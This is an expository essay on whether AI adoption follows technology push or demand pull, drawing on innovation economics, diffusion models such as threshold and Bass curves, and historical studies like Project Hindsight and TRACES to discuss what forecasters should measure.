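# Technology Push and Demand Pull in Forecasting AI Deployment

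## What technology push and demand pull mean

Technology push and demand pull are two explanations of why new technology appears and comes into use. Under technology push, change starts on the supply side, when new knowledge or a new capability makes something possible or cheaper and people then look for uses for it. Under demand pull, change starts with buyers or users, who want something and are willing to pay for it, which leads to an invention or its adoption. Economists have argued about the balance between the two since the 1960s. For artificial intelligence, the argument is about whether use will follow what the systems can do or what people and organisations want done, which affects what a forecaster should measure.

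High-fructose corn syrup, a cheap substitute for sugar, is a good example of push. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) cites a history of the syrup by a researcher named Casey, who reviewed scientific journals and industry data from 1932 to 1972. Casey traced the syrup to medical research on cell metabolism, which had nothing to do with sweeteners. The anti-malarial drugs of the Second World War are an example of pull. Malaria was an old problem, but the war created a buyer that needed better drugs quickly. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, wrote in 1945 that the search for them had gone on at a moderate pace for years until government support sped it up enormously.

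### Where the two ideas came from

Bush made that remark in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report to the US president that the National Science Foundation (NSF, 2023) has since reissued and that is the usual starting point for the push view. Bush argued that basic research is done without any practical end in mind, yet builds up the "scientific capital" that all later applications draw on. This is the reasoning behind the report's best-known line, "basic research is the pacemaker of technological progress". Bush thought that some fraction of studies would prove useful, but that no one could predict which. During the 1930s, research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it applied, had more than doubled, while research spending in universities had risen by about half. Bush wanted public money to correct the balance.

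Later readers reduced this to a sequence, which Stokes describes in *Completing the Bush Model* as basic research, applied research, development, and then production. This is the "linear model" of innovation. In its pure form, buyers have no role except to wait for the product.

Some economists replied that inventors respond to money. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, surveyed the literature and concluded that perceived profit strongly motivates invention, and that scientific knowledge matters because it changes what an invention costs to make. Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, compared a century of American railway patents with railway investment and share prices and found that they rose and fell together. Patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment did, but the swings roughly coincided after adjusting for the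 time it took to grant a patent. This timing made it unlikely that waves of invention had set off the waves of investment.

Schmookler also raised two questions that proponents of the push view still have trouble answering. If new inventions simply grow out of existing knowledge, what determines how long they take to arrive? And since only some of the useful ideas that a body of knowledge permits ever appear, what determines which ones do? Schmookler's answer was expected costs and benefits. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, reduces the position to two premises: the ability to invent is widespread and is applied where it is profitable, and a larger market attracts more inventive effort. Schmookler called the results tentative and covered only four industries (railways, farming, paper and oil refining). He also acknowledged that many inventions in paper and oil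 could not have happened without advances in chemistry.

Neither idea survived in pure form. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, wrote that linear models "badly misspecify" the causes at work. Godin and Lane (2013), in *Pushes and Pulls*, trace demand pull from its beginnings in the 1960s through the formal models of the 1970s and 1980s to its absorption into models with many factors. The distinction is still useful because knowledge changes the cost of doing something, while demand changes the reward for it. Innovation requires both, so it makes sense to ask which of them shifted when explaining a particular change.

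### Need is not the same as demand

A need is something people would like done. It becomes demand only when someone backs it with money or effort. Almost every successful product meets some need, so need alone explains little.

Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, made this point as part of a wider attack on the evidence for pull. The studies they reviewed defined "demand factors" so broadly that the term had little to do with what economists mean by market demand. According to Chidamber and Kon, Mowery and Rosenberg proposed a stricter test, under which pull requires evidence that the demand curve facing a firm has shifted.

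A demand curve shows how much buyers would purchase at each price. Suppose a law firm buys 100 pages of machine translation a month at a dollar a page. If the supplier gets cheaper and the price drops to ten cents, the firm might buy 1,000 pages. This is technology push, because the firm has moved along an unchanged demand curve. Suppose instead that the price stays at a dollar, but the firm wins several foreign clients and buys 1,000 pages. This is demand pull, because the curve itself has shifted. A chart of pages translated would look identical in both cases, and charts of this kind cause a good deal of confusion about AI adoption.

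The strict test is awkward for really new products, though, because they have no demand curve to shift. Teubal and Twiss (1979), in *On User Needs and Need Determination*, argue that innovations come before their markets and should count as responses to needs too vague for a demand curve to express. Cantner and Guerzoni (2009), in *Innovation Driving Industrial Dynamics*, recount the economist Giovanni Dosi's answer to this sort of argument: human needs are limitless, so a need cannot explain why one technology arrived and another did not, or why it arrived when it did.

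Later researchers addressed this problem by asking how well defined the need is. A developer can build to a hospital's specification of which records it wants summarised, in what format and with what error rate, but not to a general wish for less paperwork. Cantner and Guerzoni also distinguish between demand as an incentive, because a bigger market promises a bigger return, and demand as information, because users tell producers what to make. Only users who know their requirements in some detail are much use as a source of information.

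The "effort" part of the definition matters for AI because many tools cost users little or no money. An employee who says in a survey that AI should handle expense claims has expressed a need, but spending a weekend getting it to do so would show demand.

### Invention, use and speed

The debate often confuses three questions: which technologies get invented, which of them get used, and how fast use spreads. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, shows that this confusion comes from separate literatures. The sequence from basic research to development was a theory of where inventions originate. The sequence from invention to diffusion came from a dispute among anthropologists over whether distant societies had invented similar tools and customs independently or borrowed them. Some anthropologists eventually denied that plain borrowing ever occurs. Bronisław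 Malinowski held that the receiving society always readapts what it takes, in "a truly creative process". His description also fits an office adapting a chatbot to its routines reasonably well.

Technology push can lead to a product's invention even when demand drives its adoption. Corn syrup began as push, but its commercial success depended on food manufacturers who were already paying for sugar and wanted something cheaper. Studies that started from successful products were liable to miss this difference. According to AcaWiki's summary of Mowery and Rosenberg's article, *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, one of their complaints was that some of the research offered as evidence about invention was really about diffusion.

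Most of the older evidence concerns invention, whereas forecasts of AI deployment concern how widely and how quickly AI will be used. A correlation between railway investment and railway patents is not direct evidence of how many accountants will be using AI in two years. The distinction between need and demand still applies, as does Schmookler's selection problem, which for AI is the question of which of the many uses a model permits will appear. Deployment also depends on the invention of particular products, because somebody has to devise the accounting product before any accountant can adopt it.

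### From capability to reorganised work

AI is commonly classed as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, finds uses in many sectors and prompts further inventions in them. Electricity and the internet are the usual comparisons. The push and pull labels are hard to apply to such technologies. Chidamber and Kon mention a 1972 British study's observation that manufacturing depends on electricity, so push is in some sense always present. It is just as easy to argue for pull, because a technology with so many possible uses will always fit some need. It is safer to divide the path from laboratory to workplace into steps and examine each separately.

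The path starts with capability supply, which is what AI systems can do at a given date and cost. Frontier capability is the best that exists, including models developers keep to themselves, while released capability is what outsiders can use. Someone then builds a product on the available capability. Adoption is the first use of that product by a person or organisation, usually reported as a share of a population, and diffusion is the spread of adoption over time. Intensity of use is how much an adopter uses the technology, measured in hours, tasks or spending. The last stage is reorganised work, where a firm changes its processes around the tool.

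| Link | How push can act | How pull can act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier to released capability | Lower running costs or better safeguards make release feasible | Customers' willingness to pay makes release worthwhile |
| Released capability to product | Developers find a new ability and look for something to build on it | A client brings a specific problem and a budget |
| Product to adoption | The price falls, or the tool arrives inside software people already have | A backlog or staff shortage gives people a reason to try it |
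| Adoption to intensity | Better reliability lets users hand over more tasks | The user's workload comes to include more tasks worth handing over |
| Intensity to reorganised work | The system can take on a whole process instead of one step | Competition makes managers willing to pay for the upheaval |

The less visible costs tend to come in the later links. Integration cost is what an adopter spends beyond the purchase price to make a technology work, including redesigning processes, training staff, preparing data and checking output. A complementary innovation is a further invention or reorganisation that a sector needs before it can gain much from a general-purpose technology.

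In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case for slow change on these links. They divide the path into four stages, which the Second Thoughts blog post *Lab vs. Life* lists as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. (They use "diffusion" for the changes in organisations, laws and norms that support adoption, so their last stage is closer to reorganised work.) One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The need was clear and a product existed, but the tool failed when doctors had to rely on it. Another example is that 40% of US adults had used generative AI in August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.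 Those figures are now old, but they still show that the share of people who have adopted a technology can be a poor measure of how much they use it.

Adoption also affects capability. AlphaZero needed three hours of practice against itself to surpass every human at chess, while self-driving cars took some two decades because each improvement depended on experience from driving on roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI in many domains to develop more like the cars. If they are right, slow adoption also slows progress in capability, and a forecaster cannot treat capability as independent of adoption. Second Thoughts offers two replies for those who expect faster change. Some skills, especially programming, may develop well enough in the laboratory, and a sufficiently flexible system might adapt itself to a job instead of requiring the firm to rearrange the job around it. The second reply is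 central to the disagreement because such a system would reduce the integration effort on which the slow forecast depends.

### When computing power is short

AI models run on chips in data centres, and these chips may be scarce. A shortage limits capability supply. It keeps prices up, leads developers to ration access and can delay a release. Push may still be strong, however. Suppose customers want 1,000 hours of a model's work a day and the developer can serve 600. A better model comes out, and customers now want 1,500 hours, but the developer has expanded capacity only to 700. Recorded use has risen by 17%, while the amount customers want at the going price has risen by 50%. An analyst who looked only at use would conclude that the better model had made little difference.

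Waiting lists, usage caps and rising prices suggest that supply is the constraint. Idle machines, together with price cuts that attract few new users, suggest that demand is weak.

### Two simple forecasts

Technology push is the view that use follows capability. Once a system can do a task cheaply and reliably, people will soon use it for that task, even if nobody had thought to ask for it. Forecasters who hold this view should watch model releases, test results and prices. Demand pull is the view that use follows identified needs. People will use AI mainly where they already spend money or effort on a problem, and many impressive abilities will go unused. The relevant evidence is then budgets, backlogs and what workers say they want to hand over.

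Whether a forecaster assumes push or pull affects estimates of misuse exposure and governance leverage as well as sales projections. Misuse exposure is the amount of harmful use a society faces, given who has a motive, what they can access and how good the defences are. A new release could raise it sharply if use follows capability, but existing motives matter more if use follows need. Governance leverage is the difference a rule or decision makes to what is deployed. Controls on releases have more leverage under push, while rules on buyers and uses have more under pull.

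The two forecasts agree about much of what AI does, since developers tend to build for tasks that somebody already pays for. They differ when a new ability has no obvious customer: the capability forecast predicts that uses will turn up before long, while the needs forecast predicts very little use. They also differ when a new model handles a well-funded problem only slightly better than the old one did. In that case, the needs forecast still predicts heavy use, but the capability forecast predicts hardly any change.

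## Economic models of how capability and need produce adoption

A single calculation can produce both the capability forecast and the needs forecast. A potential user compares what an AI system would be worth with what it would cost to buy and make work. The system is worth more if it performs better or if solving the user's problem is more valuable. The simplest economic models of adoption consist of little more than this comparison, repeated across users who differ from one another. Other models start from how news of a product spreads or how one invention depends on another.

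### The threshold model

In a threshold model, a user adopts as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost. Let c be capability, from 0 (no use for the job) to 1 (does all of it). Let v be the value to the user of having the job done completely, P the price and I the integration cost. The user adopts when

c × v − P > I

This is the same as requiring v to exceed a cutoff of (P + I) / c, so the adopters are exactly those whose value is above the cutoff.

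Suppose values run evenly from 0 to 100 across a population of firms, the price is 5 and the integration cost is 40. A system with a capability of 0.5 is then worth having only for the 10% of firms with values above 90.

| Change | Capability | Price | Integration cost | Range of values | Cutoff | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 5 | 40 | 0–100 | 90 | 10% |
| Better system | 0.9 | 5 | 40 | 0–100 | 50 | 50% |
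| Perfect system | 1.0 | 5 | 40 | 0–100 | 45 | 55% |
| Better system, free of charge | 0.9 | 0 | 40 | 0–100 | 44 | 56% |
| Better system, easier to integrate | 0.9 | 5 | 20 | 0–100 | 28 | 72% |
| Original system, more valuable problems | 0.5 | 5 | 40 | 0–150 | 90 | 40% |

In this model, adoption rises unevenly with capability. No firm adopts below 0.45, so a developer could double a system's capability from 0.2 to 0.4 without gaining a customer. Adoption rises by 40 percentage points between 0.5 and 0.9, but by only five between 0.9 and 1.0, because the remaining firms have little to gain from even a perfect system. Making the better system free adds hardly more, since its price was a small part of the total cost. Halving the integration cost raises adoption far more than either change.

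The bottom row shows demand pull. The system is no better than at the start, but some firms now have problems worth up to 150, and adoption is four times as high. Part of the increase comes from the average value rising from 50 to 75. If the average had stayed at 50 and values had ranged from −25 to 125 (a negative value means the firm would pay to avoid the system), adoption would have reached 23%. A wider spread of values can therefore raise adoption even when the average stays the same, because a mediocre system can still be worth buying for the few firms with unusually expensive problems.

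Research on earlier business software concentrated on integration cost. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, argue that benefits deserve equal attention. They reinterpret a study of internet use at 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Establishments in large cities were more likely to run advanced internal systems, such as software for managing customer relationships, because the skilled staff these systems needed were easier to find there. Email and web browsing needed little skill, and establishments in smaller places were more likely to have them, presumably because they had more to gain from cheap contact with the outside world. Adoption of advanced tools that connected separate establishments did not differ consistently between cities and the countryside, as one would expect if the greater benefit in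 smaller places made up for the greater cost there. The study did not measure benefits directly, but differences in integration cost alone would not produce this pattern.

The model also assumes that firms know their integration cost, and many don't. Agrawal and colleagues cite research on electronic medical records which found that, six years after adoption, hospitals with few health-technology workers nearby still had much higher costs and little benefit. A survey of adoption would still count these hospitals as adopters.

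Adoption spreads over time in a threshold model because the cutoff moves. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits Paul David with showing in 1969 how this produces the S-shaped curve that most new technologies follow. If most users have middling values and only a few have very high or very low ones, a steadily falling cutoff reaches the few at the top first, then the majority in the middle, then the few at the bottom. Adoption can itself lower the cutoff. Stokey (2021) describes how a technology improves and becomes cheaper to adopt as it spreads, so early users make it easier for a broader group to follow. Hall (2003) treats what is learned during diffusion as part of the innovation process, because it improves the original invention.

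Rapid improvement also gives people a reason to wait, which the simple model leaves out. A firm might gain from today's system but still hold off because it expects next year's to be better. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared several models of when households buy solar panels. A model in which households consider only whether panels would pay off today mispredicted the number of later adopters by 43% on average. The error fell to 16% in the best model, where households also looked ahead. AI buyers face a similar choice, although a monthly subscription is much easier to give up than installed solar panels.

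### Contagion and the ceiling

Contagion models leave out the comparison of benefit and cost. People adopt because they hear about a product or see others using it, much as they catch a disease by contact. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known version in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give his equation as

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

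Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. The first bracket is the share who have not yet adopted, and the second is the rate at which they adopt. In the second bracket, p, the coefficient of innovation, is the rate at which people adopt without any influence from existing users, and q, the coefficient of imitation, measures how strongly existing users draw in others. Multiplying F by the ceiling m, the number of people who will ever adopt, gives the number of users.

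With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a year, 1% of eventual adopters join per year at the start. Once 10% have joined, the rate is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5% a year. It reaches 10.5% when half have joined and falls to 3.7% when 90% have, because few are left to persuade. The rate peaks after ln(q/p) / (p + q) years, which is nine years here.

The parameters p and q don't correspond to push and pull. People might adopt on their own because the product is impressive or because their need is urgent, and p would be the same in either case. Capability and need mostly enter through the ceiling, which in the threshold example was 10% of firms for the weak system and 50% for the better one. The basic Bass model holds the ceiling fixed, so a forecaster who fitted the model while AI was weak would have missed the potential users that later systems added. Langrené and colleagues describe extensions that help with this,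 including one in which price changes speed up or slow down adoption and one in which successive generations of a product bring in new buyers and take buyers from their predecessors.

Even when the ceiling is fixed, early data contain very little information about it. For example, two products might each gain new users at an initial rate of 100,000 a year, have the same imitation coefficient of 0.4, and differ only in that one will eventually have 10 million users and the other 100 million.

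| Time since launch | Users, ceiling of 10 million | Users, ceiling of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.56 million | 0.58 million |
| 5 years | 1.4 million | 1.6 million |
| 10 years | 5.9 million | 11.9 million |
| Eventually | 10 million | 100 million |

After three years, adoption of the two products differs by less than 4%, well within the error of most surveys. The ceiling affects growth only as the pool of people who have yet to adopt shrinks, and early on that pool has barely shrunk.

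*What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) gives the adoption ceiling as qY / (q − r) when imitation drives all adoption, where q is the imitation coefficient, Y is the current number of users and r is their current growth rate. With a million users and q at 0.40, a growth rate of 38% implies a ceiling of 20 million, while 36% implies 10 million. An error of two percentage points in measuring growth would therefore halve or double the forecast. In one case, the fitted ceiling for solar power was about 3 gigawatts, barely above the capacity already installed and half the official minimum target.

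*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that better statistics cannot remove the difficulty of forecasting a product's eventual number of users, N, early on. An unbiased estimate of N requires data on at least roughly N^(2/3) adopters, or about 10,000 people if N is a million. When imitation drives adoption, early growth is exponential and the first 10,000 users take a long time to arrive. Growing from one user to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases and growing to a million takes six, so the forecaster has to wait until about two thirds of the way to the peak in new adoptions. The wait is shorter for products that many people adopt on their own. The imitation coefficient is easier to learn than N, which may explain why early forecasts so often get the current growth rate right and the eventual number of users wrong.

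Tests on real data agree with the theorem. Baek and colleagues used Amazon reviews as a stand-in for purchases and found errors at least as large as their lower bound. In records of American flu seasons, which follow closely related mathematics, about half of the forecasts made two thirds of the way to the peak missed its height by more than 50%. When the researchers supplied the true size of the affected population, almost 90% of forecasts were within 50%. On the solar data described above, a Bass model had the largest error of any model compared, at 47%. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) cautions that every method of estimating the Bass model is unreliable early on.

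The proof covers only unbiased estimates made from the adoption record alone, so it does not apply to a forecaster who estimates the adoption ceiling from other data. For AI, the forecaster could count the workers whose tasks a system can do and who would gain enough from it to adopt it. That count again depends on capability, value and integration cost.

### Two explanations for the same curve

Threshold and contagion models can both produce an S-curve, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to determine which one explains adoption. The difference matters in practice. If people haven't adopted a product because it isn't worth it to them, developers need to improve it or cut its cost, whereas advertising is enough if people just haven't heard of it.

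Cabral proposes using average use per adopter to distinguish threshold models from contagion models. In a threshold model, the heaviest users join first and lighter ones follow, so average use falls as adoption spreads. In a contagion model, anyone might join at any time, so average use stays flat. The test is harder to apply to AI because the systems keep changing. In the threshold example, adopters had an average value of 95 at a capability of 0.5 and 75 at a capability of 0.9. If use is proportional to value alone, average use falls by about a fifth. If people also use a system more when it can do more, so that use is proportional to capability times value, average use rises by 42%. Average use can therefore rise even as lighter users keep joining.

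Network effects, where a product becomes more useful as others adopt it, complicate both models. If the effect is strong enough, the same price can support either of two levels of adoption: a low one, where hardly anyone buys a fax machine because there is almost nobody to fax, and a high one, where nearly everyone buys one because everyone else has. As the price gradually falls, the low level eventually becomes unsustainable and adoption jumps. Cabral finds signs of this in American data, where the number of fax machines rose sharply around 1987. Pages per machine first rose and then fell, which fits a threshold model with network effects. But machines were also getting cheaper and fewer people shared each one, so use per person may have kept rising, which would fit a contagion model instead.

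A jump in adoption is weak evidence of a breakthrough in capability, because when a technology has network effects, a small price cut is enough to cause such a jump.

### A model with booms and busts

The models so far let adoption rise and level off. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, built one in which demand can also collapse. (An "AI winter" is a period when funding and interest dry up, as happened after the boom of the 1980s.) Each technology in the model has a supply x, a demand y, an investment z and a market capacity u, which is the most demand the market can hold. A prime marks the rate of change:

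- Supply: x′ = bz − dx. Investment builds supply, which otherwise shrinks.
- Demand: y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy. Demand grows towards the market's capacity and drops when supply satisfies it.
- Investment: z′ = αxy − kz. Sales attract investment, which otherwise fades.
- Capacity: u rises at a rate σ when demand for related technologies exceeds the technology's own demand. It never falls.

The two most important of these quantities are α, which sets both how quickly supply satisfies demand and how strongly sales attract investment, and the diffusion rate σ, which sets how much growth in one technology enlarges the market for those linked to it. The main simulations have ten technologies, each linked to five others.

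A single technology alone behaves predictably. If α is below 0.001, supply dies out. Between 0.001 and 0.005 the market settles down, and above 0.005 it cycles regularly. Linking the technologies makes them less stable. With α and σ both at 0.001, demand overshoots and then settles. When σ rises to 0.005, irregular booms and busts begin, and they generally grow larger until demand falls to zero. Growth elsewhere in the network keeps enlarging the market, so demand recovers quickly after each bust and attracts another round of excessive investment. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the connections become unstable sooner.

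The model makes strong assumptions. Every technology has the same parameters, which Roman and Bertolotti chose to illustrate possible behaviours and did not fit to any real market. Demand disappears once it is met and returns later, which may suit a video game series better than a firm that needs its invoices processed every day. The comparison with reality relies on the model's visual resemblance to data on 6.1 million trades in non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible, between 2017 and 2021. The final collapse is also puzzling. Under the demand equation, any remaining demand starts growing again once supply has shrunk enough, so a very long slump would fit better than a permanent end.

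Roman and Bertolotti recommend slowing investment and encouraging diffusion. The second recommendation fits poorly with their model, in which faster diffusion triggers the chaos, although they argue that open standards would spread connections more evenly and so make the network more stable. They present an AI winter as plausible but don't predict when one might come. The model is most useful as a warning against misreading crashes, since investment and demand can collapse without any change in what the technology can do.

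### When core technology and applications improve each other

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg published a model of general-purpose technologies in which capability depends partly on the technology's users, instead of being set entirely outside the model. A better core technology makes it more profitable to develop applications, and more and better applications make it more profitable to improve the core. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, explain that this also works across sectors, because an application in one industry encourages improvements to the core that help every other industry using it.

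A simple numerical example shows the feedback. Suppose that each one-point improvement in the core leads application developers to improve their products by half a point, and that the core developer responds to their improvements in the same proportion. A scientific discovery improves the core by one point. Applications then gain 0.5, the core gains another 0.25, applications gain another 0.125, and so on. In total, the core improves by 1.33 points and applications by 0.67. The discovery was pure push, yet a quarter of the core's improvement came from the core developer responding to its customers, the application developers. A new customer need could have started the same loop from the applications side, and in either case a later observer would see the core and applications improving together.

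Push and pull would be hard to separate even without feedback, because capability and value multiply each other. In the threshold example, if capability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the range of values widens from 0–100 to 0–150, adoption rises from 10% to 67%. Capability accounts for 40 of those 57 percentage points if it improves first, but only 27 if the range of values widens first. The data can't show which order is correct, so a claim that push explains 70% of adoption growth (or 47%) partly reflects the choice of order. A forecaster can still ask how much adoption would change if one factor moved and the other stayed fixed.

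The model may also explain why general-purpose technologies can start slowly. Application developers wait for a better core, while the core developer waits for more applications, and each side ignores the benefits its work would bring to others. Factory electrification is the usual example of how much complementary innovation a new core technology can require.

Demand also influences which core technology gets built. Bresnahan and Yin point out that a technology must meet a widespread need to count as general-purpose, and suggest that the "information age" could also be called the age of white-collar automation. In their account, IBM's mainframes improved in step with the needs of large corporate customers, but once IBM dominated that market, its position held back further progress. Minicomputers and workstations developed among buyers whom mainframes served badly, and eventually became good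 enough to compete for IBM's customers. If AI follows this pattern, developers will improve whatever their first big customers pay for, and people with different needs may have to wait for a different product.

Kline and Rosenberg describe similar feedback within a single project. Their "chain-linked" model starts with a potential market and continues through design, testing, redesign, production and sales, with information flowing back from each stage to earlier ones. Engineers at any stage can consult existing knowledge and turn to new research when it falls short, so research need not come first. One of their examples is the Boeing 707, which did better than the Douglas DC-8 partly because Boeing quickly corrected its early mistakes about the size and range that airlines wanted.

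A product still has to succeed both technically and commercially. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of a Boeing 747, but it used at least 15 times as much fuel per passenger mile, and few travellers would pay several hundred dollars more to save a few hours. Thomas Edison's first invention was a machine for counting votes in Congress almost instantly, but several congressmen told him it was the last thing they wanted.

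In work published in 1982, Giovanni Dosi gave push and pull separate roles by distinguishing progress along an established technological path from a change of path. On an established path, engineers work with an accepted set of problems and methods, and prices and customers strongly influence which improvements they make. A new path usually depends on scientific advances and the institutions that support them, and the market then helps select among the candidates. In AI, making a language model cheaper to run would be a step along a path, while the move from hand-written rules to systems that learn from data was a change of path. The distinction is useful for forecasting because customer spending should predict steps along a path better than changes of path. It is less clear-cut in practice because people often recognise a change of path only afterwards. Cantner and Guerzoni also warn that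 technologies and markets evolve together and are hard to treat independently.

### The price and quantity test

The price of a technology can indicate why its use is rising. If suppliers can make it better or more cheaply, the price should fall. If people want it more, the price should rise.

Suppose that buyers will pay 100 − Q for the last of Q units and that sellers need a price of 20 + Q to supply it. The market settles at 40 units and a price of 60. If costs fall so that sellers need a price of only Q, use rises to 50 units and the price drops to 50. If buyers instead become willing to pay 120 − Q, use also rises to 50, but the price rises to 70. If both changes happen, use rises to 60 and the price stays at 60.

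The last case shows the limits of the test. When use rises, a lower price means that supply must have increased and a higher price means that demand must have increased, but in either case the other may have increased too. If the price is unchanged, supply and demand may both have increased with offsetting effects on price, or demand may have grown for something that suppliers can provide in any amount at the same cost.

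How much a price cut increases use also depends on buyers. As arithmetic became cheaper, its applications multiplied. Agrawal and colleagues mention the story that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, once put world demand for computers at five. If he did, he was assuming that cheaper arithmetic would hardly increase its use. The falling price counts as technology push, but it would have had little effect if people had not had many calculations they were willing to pay for at a lower price.

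The relevant price is adjusted for quality. Suppose an AI system costs $1 per attempt at a task and an employee spends $4 worth of time checking each result. If half of the attempts succeed, each finished task costs $10. If a new version succeeds 80% of the time at the same list price, the cost falls to $6.25. Similarly, the cutoff in the threshold model falls from 90 to 50 as capability improves, while the price stays at 5. A model with a lower price per word can also make a task more expensive if it produces enough additional words.

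AI prices have fallen while usage has grown, which suggests a supply shift, but several features of the market, including subsidies, make this test unreliable. A developer with patient investors may price a service below cost to win customers. Usage then rises as the price falls, just as it would after a technical advance, but some of those customers may leave when the subsidy ends. A forecaster therefore needs to know the developer's costs as well as its prices.

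When computing power is rationed, unmet demand doesn't show up in this test or in usage figures. If prices stay fixed, use will rise only when new chips arrive, which may be a year after the demand arose. Prices for guaranteed or priority access are then more informative than the standard rate.

Bundling can leave a product without a separate price. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to its office programs and raises the subscription from $20 to $23 a month. The assistant seems to cost $3, but if only one subscriber in ten uses it, the company collects an extra $30 a month for each person who does. Most subscribers may have accepted the increase to keep their spreadsheets, so neither figure measures what anyone would pay for the assistant on its own.

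The test also assumes that suppliers need a higher price to provide more. This may not hold for a technology that gets cheaper with use. If revenue from growing demand funds bigger data centres and better software, the price can fall even though the first change came from buyers, and the test would misclassify that change as push. Economists usually deal with this by looking for an event that directly affects only supply or only demand. For example, a new reporting deadline makes a bank want more documents summarised without improving any model's ability to summarise them. An unexpected delay to a chip shipment reduces supply without affecting what the bank wants done.

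## Studies of where past innovations came from

Historians of innovation seldom have an event, such as a delayed chip shipment, that lets them separate the effects of supply from those of demand. In the 1960s and 1970s, most researchers instead picked finished products, interviewed the people who had made them and traced the ideas back to a laboratory or a customer. Much of demand pull's reputation comes from this work. Researchers who used patents, industry statistics and product catalogues have reached more varied conclusions.

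### Asking innovators where their ideas came from

Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis published one of the largest interview studies in 1969. It covered 567 innovations at 121 firms in five industries, according to Chidamber and Kon's review of eight prominent studies from both sides of the debate. Interviewers asked people close to each innovation how it had begun. The main factor was a technical opportunity in 21% of cases, market factors in 45% and manufacturing factors in 30%. Myers and Marquis combined market and manufacturing factors and concluded that three quarters of the innovations were responses to demand.

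In Britain, John Langrish and three colleagues (1972) wrote case histories of 84 innovations that had won the Queen's Award, a prize for industry. They attributed 65% to need and 35% to discovery, with discovery accounting for a greater share of the larger innovations. Their definitions favoured need, because it was enough for a sales manager to realise that a product needed a new property, whereas a discovery had to involve science at the level of a graduate course. Clever engineering that used no advanced science would have been hard to count as discovery. Firms also nominated themselves for the award, which probably favoured those good at marketing.

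Langrish and colleagues also reported that they disagreed with one another about where an innovation had come from, even when they had the same facts. The split between 65% and 35% is therefore less precise than it looks.

Both studies covered mainly successes, so they could not show whether failed projects had begun differently. Project SAPPHO, run by researchers at the University of Sussex, dealt with this by matching successful innovations with failures aimed at the same market. The 1974 results covered 43 pairs, with 122 questions about each innovation. For each factor, the researchers recorded whether the successful firm had done more than its rival, less, or about the same. Successful firms understood users better, gave more attention to marketing, put someone more senior in charge, and made more use of outside scientific and technical advice. Four factors best separated successes from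 failures, and two of these were scientific, namely strength in research and development (R&D) and contact with outside experts.

Researchers often cite SAPPHO, which paired successful innovations with failed rivals in the same market, as evidence for demand pull. Chidamber and Kon object that a truly new technology would rarely have had such a rival, so the pairing may have excluded the best candidates for technology push. SAPPHO is also a poor test of market demand, because both firms in a pair were after the same buyers, so the size of the market can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. It is better evidence that firms benefit from understanding their buyers, which concerns demand as a source of information rather than as an incentive to innovate.

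In 1974, James Utterback pooled 17 studies of more than 2,000 innovations and concluded that 60% to 80% had begun as responses to market demands and user needs. Most of the studies had selected innovations in similar ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because pooling reduces random error but does not remove any bias the studies share.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

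In the 1960s, two American government agencies traced technologies back to their origins and reached nearly opposite conclusions. The Defense Department wanted to know what its research money had bought. Its final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons systems and other major equipment, including the Polaris missile, naval mines and a transport aircraft. Teams of specialists compared each system with its predecessor and looked for the "events" behind the improvements, each defined as a new idea together with the work that first tested it.

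In *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson reported that improvements over an earlier system came from combining many innovations, only 10% of which had existed when that system was designed. The study's teams documented 710 scientific and technological events, of which 61% had a specific system requirement as their objective. More than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. The Department of Defense had paid, directly or indirectly, for about 95% of the knowledge used, compared with the roughly 60% expected from its share of spending in the same fields.

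The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a response, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory method for studying unstable molecules). TRACES found that all five originated in research with no practical mission. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), such research made up about 70% of the events traced and peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of ferrites, for example, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, includes a burst of work on magnetic materials in the 1930s and ends with commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

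Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each project looked. TRACES went back to the 1850s, but Hindsight counted only work done after 1945, and its teams finished collecting data in 1967. Hindsight estimated that basic research aimed at an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapons system, while some undirected research took 20 or more. A physicist's discovery in 1950 that took 20 years to reach a weapons system would have been too late to count.

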